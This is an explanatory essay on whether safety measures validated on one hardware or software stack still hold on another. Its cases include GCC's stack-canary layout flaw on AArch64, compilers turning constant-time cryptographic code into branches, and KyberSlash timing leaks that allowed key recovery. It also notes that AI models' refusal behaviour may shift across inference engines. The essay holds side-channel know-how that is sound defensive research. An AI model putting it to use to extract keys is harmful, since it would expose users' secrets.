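# Whether safety measures validated on one hardware or software stack transfer to another

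## What a safety measure assumes about the stack beneath it

The stack beneath a program or trained AI model consists of the compiler that translated the code, the libraries, the drivers, the processor or accelerator, and their settings. For a model, it also includes the inference engine, which loads the trained weights and produces outputs. Developers add safety measures to the programs and models that run on the stack. For example, cryptographers write code whose running time does not depend on the key, and compilers insert checks for corrupted memory. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers to catch what the training misses. A measure's protected property is the statement it is meant to make true.

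Engineers test or prove that property on one stack. Then somebody upgrades the compiler, rents a different processor or moves the model to a faster inference engine. The property transfers if it still holds on the new stack. A failure to transfer is easy to overlook, because the program can still give correct results and the model can keep the same weights.

### One compiler flag on two processors

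In September 2023 Arm, the company behind the AArch64 instruction set, disclosed a failure of this sort in GCC, one of the two main open-source C compilers. GCC's `-fstack-protector` option guards against buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an array and overwrites adjacent memory. A function's arrays live on the call stack, a region of memory in which every active function has a frame for its local variables. (This is a different "stack" from the hardware and software stack.) The frame often also holds the return address, where execution continues after the function finishes. An attacker who overwrites that address can choose what the program does next.

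The option puts a secret value, the canary, into the frame and adds a check at the end of the function. If the canary has changed, the check calls an error routine that terminates the program. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) explains that on x86-64 Linux with the GNU C library, the canary is a random 64-bit value that ends in zeros. Because string functions stop at a zero, it is hard to use one to write past the canary without changing it. The technique assumes that the canary lies between the place where an overrun is likely to start and the data it protects, according to MITRE's *Stack Frame Canary Validation*.

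On x86-64, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors, the premise holds almost by construction. The call instruction writes the return address to the call stack before the called function runs. The stack grows toward lower addresses, so everything the function then allocates on it lies below the return address. Overflows run toward higher addresses, so they reach the canary before the return address.

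On AArch64, by contrast, a call leaves the return address in a register, x30, and the function copies it to the call stack only if it calls another function. *Program Stack Layout on AMD64 and AArch64* (Marsh, 2024) shows this with a worked example. Because the function makes this copy, the compiler decides where in the frame it goes. GCC put it near the bottom, below the fixed-size local variables. It may have done so because, in most functions, a single instruction could then reserve the whole frame and store both the return address and the frame pointer, according to a message in GCC's developer archive (GCC, 2017).

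Fixed-size arrays remained safe in this layout, because an overflow from them still ran up into the canary. Arrays sized at run time, which C programmers create as variable-length arrays or with `alloca()`, were not safe, because the compiler placed them at the bottom of the frame, directly below the saved registers. An overflow from one of these arrays reached the return address before the canary, so an attacker who chose its length carefully could overwrite the address and leave the canary intact.

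| Order in the frame | x86-64 | AArch64, GCC before the fix | AArch64, GCC after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest addresses | return address | canary | return address |
| | canary | fixed-size locals | canary |
| | fixed-size locals | return address | fixed-size locals |
| Lowest addresses | run-time-sized arrays | run-time-sized arrays | run-time-sized arrays |

The flag still applied to these functions. GCC's manual, as quoted in *arm stack guard* (2023), lists functions that call `alloca()` among those that receive a guard. The canary was in place, and the check ran and passed. LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) adds that these arrays are arguably more prone to overflow than other locals, since fixed locals are often single numbers or pointers, to which nobody writes variable-length data.

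According to Suckevicz's (2023) entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, every GCC release that targeted AArch64 had the flaw. Arm also examined GCC for its 32-bit processors and Clang for both instruction sets, and believed that none of them had it. Sandiford (2023) fixed the flaw in the patch series *aarch64* by moving the saved registers above the locals in every function that has a guard. In one of the patch's tests, an array of 64 integers fills bytes 8 to 263 above the stack pointer, the canary sits at byte 264, and the saved frame pointer and return address begin at byte 272. Sandiford pushed the change to all active branches and prepared versions for releases back to GCC 7. Programs already in use did not get the fix until somebody recompiled them.

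The repair nearly weakened another protection. GCC can also break large allocations into chunks and touch each one, so that a program cannot jump over the guard page at the end of its call stack. The old code could miss a page only when a function call had thousands of arguments. Suckevicz records that under the new layout, more than 64k of local variables would have been enough to cause a miss, so Sandiford fixed both problems together.

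The severity of the flaw is disputed. An attacker still needs a program with an overflow in the affected kind of array, and the GCC project argues that this makes the flaw a missed hardening and not a vulnerability in itself. MITRE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023), the public record of the flaw, is tagged "disputed", gives a medium severity score of 4.8 out of 10, and lists Siemens industrial controllers and network equipment as affected. The Linux kernel was probably unaffected, since its developers had already stopped using variable-length arrays. The GCC project disputes the label, but acknowledges in its own description that the protection was missing.

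Changing the compiler can change the layout of the stack frame even when the processor stays the same. Depuydt and colleagues compiled thousands of deliberately faulty programs from the Juliet test suite with GCC and Clang, for the same x86-64 machine and with the same option, `-fstack-protector-strong`. At the common optimisation level `-O2`, canaries caught 899 of the test cases under GCC and 1,880 under Clang. They attribute the gap mainly to the order in which each compiler places neighbouring arrays and to different treatment of `alloca()`, but caution that biases in the test suite may account for part of it. Juliet was designed for tools that analyse code without running it, so the counts are a poor estimate of security in real software, but they are good evidence that the same flag provides different amounts of protection under the two compilers.

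### What each layer fixes and what it leaves open

The C language does not specify where GCC should put the return address. The C standard describes an abstract machine, and a compiler may emit any machine code that has the right visible effects within it. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson point out in *What you get is what you C* that this machine deliberately excludes side effects such as timing and patterns of memory access, so a programmer has no way to specify them. The standard also leaves some behaviour within the machine open, to varying degrees. Where behaviour is unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, the compiler may choose any of the options without documenting its choice. Where it is implementation-defined, such as the size of a type, the compiler's developers must document their choice. Where it is undefined, the standard imposes no requirements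 at all. Division by zero is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the programmer's own test for a zero divisor. Writing past the end of an array, which the canary guards against, is also undefined, so the language guarantees nothing about its consequences.

The calling convention sits below the language and lets separately compiled functions call each other. Four years before the flaw became public, the Arm engineer Mark Rutland (2019) wrote in *tracing/arm* that the AArch64 convention allows the saved frame pointer and return address to lie anywhere in a frame, and that GCC "happens to" put them below the local variables.

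The next layer is the instruction set, the published interface of a processor. It specifies which values end up in registers and memory after each instruction, but usually not how long the instruction takes or what it leaves in the caches. Those depend on the microarchitecture, the internal design of a particular chip, which can differ completely between two chips that run the same binary.

Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard for arithmetic on fractional numbers. It requires that a single addition or multiplication return the exact result, rounded to a representable number in a prescribed way. It does not specify the order in which a program adds a long list of numbers, and the order matters because rounding happens at every step. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1 while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, and both results conform to the standard.

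A model's output text depends on several layers of software and hardware, and the interfaces between them leave some behavior unspecified. The model's weights and architecture define a long calculation. Compute kernels, the routines that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication, perform it in limited precision and in whatever order suits the accelerator. The inference engine chooses the kernels, the number format and how many users' requests to process together. At the top, an API accepts a prompt with some settings and returns text. The API normally fixes the format of the exchange but seldom guarantees the same text from the next version of the engine or from another accelerator, and small numerical differences can change which word comes next. Refusal training works only through the scores that these layers compute, and none of their interfaces guarantees anything about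 refusals.

### When a result carries over

A validation result is a claim about a property, a measure, and a hardware and software stack. "The stack protector works" specifies only the measure. The full claim would be that, in programs compiled for x86-64 by a given GCC version (the stack), the canary check (the measure) prevents any function from returning through an address that a contiguous overflow of its arrays has changed (the property). Specifying the stack makes it clear that the claim does not cover AArch64.

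The wording of the property matters as much as the name of the stack. Recent Intel and AMD processors offer a shadow stack, a protected second copy of each return address, which the processor compares with the ordinary copy when a function returns. Wherever it is active, the shadow stack guarantees that no function returns through a changed address. It does not guarantee that every overflow is detected, because an overflow that stops short of the return address leaves the two copies identical. At `-O2`, the shadow stack caught 1,102 of the Juliet cases under GCC and 2,069 under Clang. When Depuydt and colleagues changed Clang to arrange the frame as it would for a canary, but without adding one, the shadow stack caught 3,185.

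Transfer can be shown by argument or by testing. An argument requires listing every behaviour of the stack that the measure relies on and checking that both the old stack and the new one guarantee it. If the safety property follows from the measure and those behaviours alone, it holds on both stacks. If any of those behaviours lacks a guarantee on the new stack, the argument fails and somebody has to test. The canary, for example, needs the return address to lie above every array. The call instruction provides that on x86-64, but nothing did on AArch64, and no amount of testing on x86-64 could have established it there.

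So the strength of such an argument depends on how well each item is supported. The best support is specified behaviour, which a public standard or instruction set requires of every conforming product. For example, the x86-64 instruction set requires the call instruction to push the return address.

Behaviour that a vendor documents for named products is a weaker guarantee, but often good enough. The Linux kernel, for example, depends on signed integers wrapping around when they overflow. Standard C leaves this undefined, so the kernel's developers use a documented GCC option, `-fwrapv`. Shadow stacks on Intel and AMD machines also rely on documented support. They require a processor from a listed generation, Linux kernel 6.6 or later with the right build setting, a recent C library and an explicit opt-in when the program starts. If any of these is missing, the program still runs normally,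 but without the shadow stack. This kind of guarantee covers only the products the vendor lists, so a team that changes stacks has to check the list again.

The remaining sort is behaviour that people have merely observed. GCC's old frame layout was stable for years, which made it tempting to rely on. A Linux tool that reports how much call-stack space each function uses was written for the x86-64 order, so on Arm it attributed stack use to the wrong function. Rutland was replying to a patch that made the tool use the Arm order there. He warned that this order, too, could change or differ from one function to the next. Since Sandiford's fix it has done both, because functions with a guard use the new layout and the rest keep the old one. The results of testing a model's refusals on one inference engine are also mostly observed behaviour of this kind.

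Even a sound argument from specifications assumes that the product conforms to them, and products have bugs. *Broken Stack Smashing Protection in GCC ARM Compilers* (Johnston, 2023) reports that some GCC releases for 32-bit Arm microcontrollers compared the canary's address instead of its value, an error in the check itself rather than in the layout. Some testing on the new stack is therefore worthwhile even when the argument looks complete, though it can be lighter.

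### Why functional tests miss the loss

The 32-bit bug also shows how long such a loss can last. A blogger described it in May 2021. Two years later Baz (2023) wrote to GCC's bug list that nobody had formally reported it, so it had neither a fix nor an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Programs built with the faulty compiler ran normally. Functional tests would normally miss the fault, because they compare a program's output with the expected output, and a canary affects the output only after something has already gone wrong. Compiling a great deal of software with a hardening option switched on proves, as Depuydt and colleagues observe, that the option does not interfere with normal operation, but it is not evidence that the option protects anything.

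Canaries are simple to test in principle, by running a program with an overflow and seeing whether the check stops it. A single run in which the check fails is enough to refute the property. Many security properties can't be refuted by a single run because they compare two runs.

Secrecy of a cryptographic key is the standard case. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an observer can infer secret data. Suppose a program returns x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0, and that the compiler turns this into a branch. The two paths may take different times, and an observer with a good clock learns the bit. Constant-time code avoids this. Its branches, its memory addresses and any instructions of variable duration do not depend on secrets. For the example, the programmer builds a mask m that is all ones when the bit is 1 and all zeros otherwise, and computes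 (x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m), which performs the same steps either way. (A compiler may recognise the trick and put the branch back.)

A functional test of this program checks that f(x, y, b) has the expected value for some secret bit b. Let T(x, y, b) be everything an observer can measure while the program runs on a given stack. Keeping b secret requires that T(x, y, 0) = T(x, y, 1) for all x and y. No single run can violate this property, since any running time is harmless if the other bit would have produced the same one. Because f is the same on every correct stack but T is different on each, a program can pass every functional test on two stacks and keep b secret on only one of them.

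Refusals are closer to the canary, because one harmful answer is a violation on its own. But a test has to contain the prompt that provokes that answer, and general quality benchmarks mostly don't include such prompts. To attribute the failure to the stack, a tester must also run the same prompt with the same weights on both stacks and compare the results. A flip is a change of label between the two runs, for instance from safe to unsafe.

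Speculative execution widens the gap between f and T. When a processor reaches a branch whose outcome has not yet been computed, it predicts the outcome and keeps executing. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, and the registers and memory again match the instruction set's specification. However, the caches may still hold data fetched on the wrong path, which the program never took according to the C standard. An attacker can detect this by timing later memory accesses.

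## How compilers undo protections written in source code

In C, the branch-free selection between `x` and `y` described above can be written as follows:

```c
uint32_t select(uint32_t x, uint32_t y, bool bit) {
    uint32_t m = -(uint32_t)bit;
    return (x & m) | (y & ~m);
}
```

On the first line, `bit` is a `bool`, so it can only be 0 or 1. The second line negates it as an unsigned 32-bit number. Zero stays zero, while 1 wraps around to 2³² − 1, which is 32 ones in binary. The third line uses the result as a mask to pick `x` or `y`.

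An optimiser can go through the same two cases. The mask has only two possible values, and the function returns `x` for one and `y` for the other, so it always gives the same result as `bit ? x : y`, which is C for "x if the bit is 1, otherwise y". The C standard therefore allows the compiler to replace one with the other.

*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) traced this replacement to InstCombine, a pass in LLVM, the framework underneath Clang. The pass matches arithmetic against a large set of patterns and substitutes simpler equivalents. Here it produces a single `select` instruction in LLVM's intermediate representation, the largely processor-independent form in which most optimisation takes place. A `select` picks one of two values based on a condition, but doesn't specify how the processor should do so. That depends on the instructions generated by the back end, the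 part of the compiler that targets a particular processor.

On x86-64 the back end often uses `cmov`, a conditional move, whose timing did not depend on the condition in the measurements that Simon and colleagues cite. Intel's original 32-bit instruction set, i386, has no conditional move. For that target, Clang compiled essentially the code above into a test of the bit and a jump, which introduced the branch that the programmer had tried to avoid. If the bit is 1, the processor jumps to an instruction that loads `x`, and otherwise it loads `y`.

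Simon and colleagues wrote the selection in four ways and compiled each with three versions of Clang for i386, both as a library function and inlined into the calling code. At `-O2`, Clang 3.0 produced a branch in three of the eight cases, and Clang 3.3 and 3.9 produced one in six. When the bit was declared as an integer, which keeps the compiler from inferring that it can only be 0 or 1, the newer versions branched in three cases, all of them inlined into callers that still passed a Boolean. Only one way of writing the function, which spread the computation over small helper functions, never produced a branch.

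### The branch in the ML-KEM reference code

ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, is a method for establishing a shared key that NIST, the US standards institute, standardised in 2024 as a defence against quantum computers. In the reference code, the function `poly_frommsg` turns a secret 32-byte message into 256 numbers, with 0 for each 0 bit and 1665 for each 1 bit. It negates each bit to get a mask and combines the mask with 1665. A recipient runs this function on a message it has just decrypted with its private key, so a leak here exposes data that depends on the key.

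Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal from a security company to the LLVM developers, reprints the code from a 2024 report by Purnal, along with the instructions that Clang generates for x86-64 at `-O1`. A `bt` instruction copies the message bit into a processor flag. The flag determines whether the next instruction, `jae`, jumps, and the `mov` after it runs on only one of the two paths.

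Unlike i386, this processor has a conditional move. Geimer and Maurice (2025) found in *Fun with flags* that Clang's x86 back end generates a `cmov` and then removes it. A late pass, cmov conversion, replaces conditional moves in innermost loops with jumps when it estimates that the jumps will be predictable enough to run faster. When Geimer and Maurice compiled the function with loop unrolling and vectorisation switched off, to match the conditions of the original report, Clang 18 introduced the leak but Clang 12 did not. Anyone who upgraded from Clang 12 to Clang 18 with such options lost the protection, even though the source code and processor were the same and the function still computed every coefficient correctly.

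### Deleted wipes

Compilers can also remove a protection outright. A program should overwrite a key after its last use so that no copy stays in memory for a later bug to expose. Programmers usually do this by calling `memset` to fill the buffer with zeros just before the function returns. But the buffer ceases to exist at the return and nothing reads the zeros, so the compiler removes the call because it has no effect on the program's results. Simon and colleagues report that both GCC and Clang perform this dead-store elimination when optimisation is on. Functional tests do not detect the missing call, since a correct C program never reads a buffer that no longer exists.

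The 2011 C standard includes a function for wiping memory, `memset_s`, whose calls a compiler must not remove, but many C toolchains do not support it. OpenSSL used a wiping routine with deliberately convoluted arithmetic. mbedTLS wrote zeros one byte at a time through a `volatile` pointer, which is supposed to make the compiler carry out every access. Neither method was firmly guaranteed to work. LLVM developers had concluded in a discussion that a compiler may remove even volatile writes to a local buffer if the buffer's address never leaves the function and nothing can read the result. Some programmers put the wiping function in a separate file, where the compiler cannot inspect it while compiling the caller. Link-time optimisation, which typically makes programs 5–10% faster, removes this protection because it works across files.

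Even when a wipe survives compilation, it can miss copies of the secret. When a function needs more registers than the processor has, the compiler stores some of their contents on the call stack, in slots that match no variable in the source, so the programmer has no way to name or clear them. Simon and colleagues tracked secret data through runs of OpenSSL, mbedTLS and GnuPG and found a lot of it left on the call stack, mostly in pieces of about 64 bits.

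Their remedy was an annotation for Clang that clears a function's registers and stack space when it returns. The compiler inserts the clearing code after its back-end optimisations, so that none of them can remove it. To cover the whole program, they also had to recompile the C library and the compiler's own support routines. They had to allow for signals as well, because when a signal interrupts a program, the Linux kernel saves the program's registers on the program's call stack. When a function ends by calling another, the compiler may also replace the call with a plain jump to save time, and clearing code placed after the call then never runs.

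### How often this happens in real libraries

Simon and colleagues tested constant-time selection mainly on small examples. Schneider and colleagues examined eight cryptographic libraries whose documentation lists side-channel resistance as a goal.

The tool runs each compiled program in an emulator with different keys but the same random numbers, and records every branch and memory address. Only the key changes, so any difference between two recordings must come from it. The tool ran each target, meaning one algorithm in one binary, eight times. Because it uses an emulator, it could test programs for six architectures on ordinary Intel and AMD machines. The tests took about seven days of computing.

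| | Covered by *Breaking Bad* |
|---|---|
| Libraries | HACL\*, Libsodium, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL, OpenSSL, WolfSSL, MbedTLS |
| Algorithms | up to 11 per library, including AES, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| Architectures | x86-64, i386, 32-bit Arm, AArch64, RISC-V, MIPS |
| Compilers | 9 versions of GCC and 13 or 14 of LLVM (the paper gives both numbers) |
| Optimisation levels | `-O0`, `-O1`, `-O2`, `-O3`, `-Ofast`, `-Os` and, for LLVM, `-Oz` |
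| Binaries | 6,608 attempted, 5,716 compiled |
| Targets | 44,604 attempted, 37,818 completed |

Of the 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Some binaries may have had both, so the share with either kind of leak is between 7.5% and about 14%. The paper also reports 13,341 individual issues, but that number is inflated because the tool counts the same code again wherever the compiler has copied it. RSA in HACL\* and Curve25519 in Botan account for 88% of those issues. Other accounts of the study give different figures. For example, Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* gives 19 libraries and five compilers, while the paper gives eight libraries and two compilers.

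A leak can be blamed on the compiler only if it was not already in the source. Schneider and colleagues therefore kept a hand-made list of functions that leak as written and removed them from the results, which may have hidden some compiler-made leaks in the same functions. Leaks remained in HACL\*, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL and Libsodium, though Libsodium had only two. The results for OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS were clean, but the study did not consider code protected by blinding, which hides timing differences behind random values. All three libraries use blinding for RSA and the P-256 elliptic curve.

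HACL\* comes with a formal proof that its source has no secret-dependent branches or memory addresses. The function that leaked is a conditional move built on the same kind of mask as `select`. For 32-bit Arm and MIPS, LLVM 14 and 15 replaced the mask at the size-saving levels `-Os` and `-Oz` with code that computes the address of the chosen value and loads only that value. An attacker who can observe the cache may therefore learn which value was chosen. For RISC-V and i386, LLVM emitted branches. The proof still holds because it covers only the source. The HACL\* developers advise users to compile it with a formally verified compiler, but many people use GCC or Clang. In a newer version of the library, the tool also flagged the code that multiplies points on the curve, this time on x86-64 as well, though Schneider and colleagues were not sure that the cause was the same.

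Compiled code can leak a secret even when it uses a conditional move. In BearSSL's modular exponentiation, which RSA uses, LLVM 15 on x86-64 used `cmov` to choose between two addresses. The program then read from the chosen address, and the read leaked the secret.

Compilers have also undone protections other than masks. Botan's AES-GCM code computes a carry that is either zero or a fixed constant and XORs it with another number. LLVM 15 for RISC-V added a branch that skips the XOR when the carry is zero. This is a poor optimisation, since XOR is among the fastest operations a processor has, and the back ends for the more popular architectures removed the branch again. GCC did something similar to Botan's 128-bit addition on MIPS and i386, even at `-O0`, which turns off nearly all optimisation. In BoringSSL, LLVM split one branch with a compound condition into two, and which of them the program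 takes reveals part of the condition.

Leaks occurred on every architecture, but were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and i386 than on x86-64, AArch64 and 32-bit Arm. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to library developers concentrating on the mainstream processors. That explanation is plausible but untested, and weaker compiler back ends for the less popular processors clearly contribute too. Newer compilers introduced more leaks than older ones, with a sharp increase at LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks aggressively.

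The study found no way to tell from the source alone whether a mask is safe. A widely copied implementation of the Poly1305 authentication code remained protected under every compiler tested. Leaks appeared when Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to similar code, such as moving the mask selection into its own function. Yet in experiments by Simon and colleagues, splitting the code into small functions was the only thing that reliably prevented leaks.

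The tool finds leaks but cannot prove that there are none, and it does not check for instructions whose duration varies with their operands. The study also did not assess how exploitable each leak is. Some could reveal a whole key, others a single bit or nothing usable. The percentages therefore measure how often compilation breaks the coding discipline, and are only weak evidence of how many products an attacker could break.

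*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) covers a wider range of compilers, using an automated pipeline called DOCC that works with six. In five major libraries and a set of lightweight algorithms proposed to NIST, DOCC found violations in 93 of 127 algorithms but only 1,845 of 12,917 test cases (14%). Since most algorithms failed at least one test case even though most cases passed, a pass under one compiler configuration is weak evidence about another. These figures are not comparable with those from ETH Zürich, because DOCC can also flag variable-time instructions and leaks during speculative execution.

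### The passes responsible

Developers who know which optimisation causes a leak can switch it off. Geimer and Maurice compiled the same programs with an old and a new version of each compiler, Clang 12 and 18 and GCC 9 and 13, at `-O3` and `-Os`. A leak that only the new version produces must come from the compiler, so they did not have to show first that all of the source was free of leaks. They ran each of the 152 binaries with 16 random secrets under Microwalk, a tool that compares execution traces, and matched every leak to a line of source code. Their test set included routines from BearSSL and MbedTLS and small examples that compilers were known to break.

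InstCombine was harmless by itself, because a `select` can still become a `cmov`. Later passes caused the damage, and three of them in succession broke the protection in BearSSL's RSA code. That code looks up an entry in a table without revealing which one. An outer loop goes through all the entries, and an inner loop copies each entry word by word through a mask that is non-zero only for the wanted entry. Because the mask does not change during the inner loop, loop unswitching moved the choice outside it, and the program then ran the inner loop only for the wanted entry.

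With loop unswitching off, vectorisation caused the leak instead. The vectorised code processes four words at a time, and since x86 has no conditional move for several values at once, the back end used a branch. With vectorisation off as well, cmov conversion replaced the remaining `cmov` with a jump. The leak disappeared only after Geimer and Maurice had disabled all three optimisations. In BearSSL's signature code, however, loop unrolling led to a different kind of vectorisation that happened to turn the `select` back into a mask, and switching off unrolling brought a leak back.

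GCC did better in these tests. It simplifies mask arithmetic less aggressively, and it has a pass that converts branches into branch-free code. The leaks it added came from code with C's `?:` operator, which GCC treats as a branch from the start. If another optimisation rearranges that branch before the pass runs, the pass can no longer convert it.

| Compiler | Optimisation | Flags that disable it |
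|---|---|---|
| Clang | loop unswitching | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| Clang | loop vectorisation | `-fno-vectorize` |
| Clang | cmov conversion | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false` `-mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
| GCC | loop unswitching | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | jump threading (merges overlapping conditions) | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | path splitting (copies the end of a loop body into both sides of a branch) | `-fno-split-paths` |

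At `-O3`, these flags removed every leak that Clang 18 and GCC 13 had added to constant-time source code in the test set. On average, the full Clang set slowed BearSSL by 3.3% and MbedTLS by less than 1%, while the GCC set slowed them by 0.4% and 1.1%, respectively. These averages are small compared with the variation between individual benchmarks.

The flags add little overhead and need no change to the source, but the evidence that they work comes from tests of two compiler versions on 64-bit x86. Microwalk cannot analyse 32-bit programs, so the tests leave out i386, where the back end has no conditional move available. Clang's flags for unswitching and cmov conversion are undocumented, so a later release could rename them or change their effect without notice. Geimer and Maurice point out that other passes may cause leaks that their test programs did not trigger.

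### What the other remedies guarantee

Many C libraries use value barriers, typically an empty piece of inline assembly declared to modify the mask. The compiler does not analyse the assembly, so it must allow for the mask now holding any value, and the argument from two cases no longer applies. This works on GCC and Clang, which both support the necessary form of inline assembly, but it hides information at only one point in the program. The compiler can still add a branch later. *[RFC] Constant Time Execution Guarantees in LLVM*, an earlier proposal to the LLVM developers, calls the approach a rabbit hole, because each more aggressive optimiser may require more barriers.

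Writing the `cmov` itself in inline assembly gives the programmer much more control, but it requires a separate version for every instruction set. Libraries commonly fall back on plain C for architectures without one, and these tend to be where compilers did worst. Some compilers can also change inline assembly. A commenter on *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* notes that LLVM has been able to parse it since about 2010 and may replace it with equivalent code on x86. Geimer and Maurice mention a Sun compiler that treated inline assembly as a template to optimise. Writing complete routines in separate assembly files avoids the compiler altogether. Researchers have formally verified some of these routines, but mainly for the most popular processors, because each architecture takes considerable work.

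A better solution would be for the programmer to tell the compiler what the code is for. Simon and colleagues added a function to Clang that does this, `__builtin_ct_choose`, which the optimiser handles as an indivisible operation and the compiler turns into a `cmov` instruction on x86-64 at the end. It made OpenSSL's X25519 key exchange less than 1% slower than OpenSSL's own selection functions did, and it made an RSA exponentiation about 4% faster, but LLVM never adopted it.

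Trail of Bits proposed a successor, `__builtin_ct_select`, in August 2025. The compiler turns it into a conditional move on x86-64 and AArch64 and into mask arithmetic on other architectures, after the passes that would undo it have run. According to the company, the function preserved constant-time behaviour at every optimisation level tried in early tests with the ETH Zürich group. It protects only selections that a programmer has rewritten to use it, so a comparison elsewhere in the same code can still become a branch. Tatham (2025), reviewing *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, pointed out that on Arm the protection sometimes holds only while a processor setting called DIT is on.

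The function was still under review in May 2026. Friedman (2025) was "generally skeptical of this approach" in a review of *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, and on 15 May Arsenault (2026), reviewing the same patch, asked for a missing test. A week later the developers were still revising the AArch64 part, *Native ct.select support for ARM64*. The LLVM 23.1.0 release notes do not list the new operation among the changes to the intermediate representation or code generation, so it was probably still missing from that release, and code written for it would need a fallback.

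Compilers proved to preserve constant-time execution give the strongest guarantee. Ordinary compiler correctness covers only a program's results, so this preservation needs its own theorem. Let L(P, k) be the sequence of branches and memory addresses that a program P produces with the secret k, and let C(P) be the compiled program. The theorem states that if L(P, k) = L(P, k′) for all secrets k and k′, then L(C(P), k) = L(C(P), k′) for all k and k′. Barthe and colleagues proved this for a version of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. With such a compiler, a proof that the source is constant-time, like the one for HACL\*, also applies to the binary.

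Few projects use it. Schneider and colleagues, like Geimer and Maurice, cite its slower code and shorter list of supported processors. As an interim measure, Schneider and colleagues recommend that every release of a library state the architectures, operating systems, compilers and flags on which its developers tested it. Users could then choose a tested configuration.

Even the theorem does not cover instruction timing, because L records which branches a program takes and which addresses it accesses, but not how long each instruction takes. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others.

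## Instructions and caches that leak timing on some processors only

Even if a compiler leaves a constant-time program intact, so that the binary takes the same branches and accesses the same addresses for every key, the running time can still depend on the key. This can happen when the binary passes secret values to an instruction with operand-dependent latency, which takes longer for some inputs than for others. The instructions with this property differ from chip to chip.

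### Dividing by 3329

When the recipient of an ML-KEM message decrypts it, the result is 256 noisy numbers between 0 and 3328, and the code has to round each of them to one secret bit. Numbers near either end of the range stand for 0, and numbers near the middle stand for 1. Until December 2023 the reference code did this in one line, where `t` is the noisy number and `KYBER_Q` is 3329:

```c
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1;
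```

The line doubles `t`, adds 1664, divides by 3329 and keeps the lowest bit of the quotient. The numerator lies between 1664 and 8320, so the quotient is 0, 1 or 2, and its lowest bit is 1 only when the quotient is 1. The line contains no branch and no table lookup.

Division instructions take a variable amount of time on many processors, but a C compiler doesn't always use one to divide. Because the divisor here is the constant 3329, the compiler can multiply by a precomputed number instead. For every numerator n in this range, n/3329 rounded down equals 80,636n/2²⁸ rounded down, and dividing by a power of two is a shift. A programmer who compiles the line and finds a multiplication in the assembly could reasonably conclude that the code is safe.

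*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this conclusion covers only the build the programmer inspected. GCC 14.1 for x86-64 avoids the division instruction at every level from `-O0` to `-O3` but emits it at `-Os`, a common setting for embedded systems. GCC 14.1 for 32-bit MIPS emits a division even when optimising for speed. The FAQ on the *KyberSlash* website adds that GCC for RISC-V does so at both `-Os` and `-O3`. On a Raspberry Pi 2, GCC by default does not assume that the processor has a division instruction, although it does, so at `-Os` it calls a software routine that branches on its inputs.

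Whether a division leaks timing then depends on the processor. The table shows where the time to divide by 3329 changes within the range of values this line uses.

| Processor | Change in duration as the numerator rises from 1664 to 8320 |
|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-M4 | from 3 to 5 cycles at 2048 |
| Arm Cortex-A55 | from 3 to 4 cycles at 8192 |
| Arm Cortex-A72 | from 3 to 5 cycles at 3329 |
| AMD Zen 2 | 1 cycle slower at 8192 |
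| SiFive U74 (RISC-V) | 62 cycles faster at 2048, then 1 cycle slower at 4096 and again at 8192 |
| Arm Cortex-A7 with GCC's software routine | 20 cycles slower at 3329, 2 more at 4096, 1 more at 8192 |

The same AArch64 binary can leak different information on the Cortex-A55 and the Cortex-A72. A fast division on the A72 means that the quotient is 0, while a slow division on the A55 means that it is 2. An attacker normally cannot time a single division, but the differences show up in the total time of a decapsulation, the operation that recovers the shared key.

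Bernstein and colleagues call this leak KyberSlash1. KyberSlash2 is a similar set of divisions in the code that compresses ciphertexts. A sender's ciphertext is public, so the divisions are harmless when the sender runs them. But the recipient re-encrypts the decrypted message to check that the ciphertext was valid, and for a maliciously chosen ciphertext the result depends on the private key. The numerators also cover a wider range in KyberSlash2, which generally makes the timing differences larger.

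On three Arm processors, the team recovered complete private keys from timings:

| Processor | Leak | Parameter set | Decapsulations | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | KyberSlash1 | Kyber512 | up to 1,835,008 | 10 of 10, in 2 to 3½ hours each |
| Cortex-M4, timed on the chip itself | KyberSlash2 | Kyber768 | 6,144 | 10 of 10, in about 4 minutes each |
| Cortex-M4, timed by a second board | KyberSlash2 | Kyber768 | 24,576 | 10 of 10, in about 20 minutes each |
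| Cortex-A55 (a smartphone processor) | KyberSlash2 | Kyber768 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

The attack on the A55 took 6,000 times as many decapsulations as the easiest one on the M4, because timings on the A55 were much noisier. The effort needed to attack one chip is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to attack another, even when both leak through the same line of code.

The maintainers of the reference code replaced the divisions with explicit multiplications in December 2023, and at least twelve other libraries made similar changes. The compiler no longer has divisions to emit, but the code now relies on constant-time multiplication, which some processors lack. The FAQ mentions IBM's PowerPC RS64 IV, and several embedded processors have the same problem.

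### Prefetchers that treat data as addresses

Even a program that does only constant-time arithmetic has to load its secrets from memory. The usual rules allow this as long as the program never uses a secret as an address.

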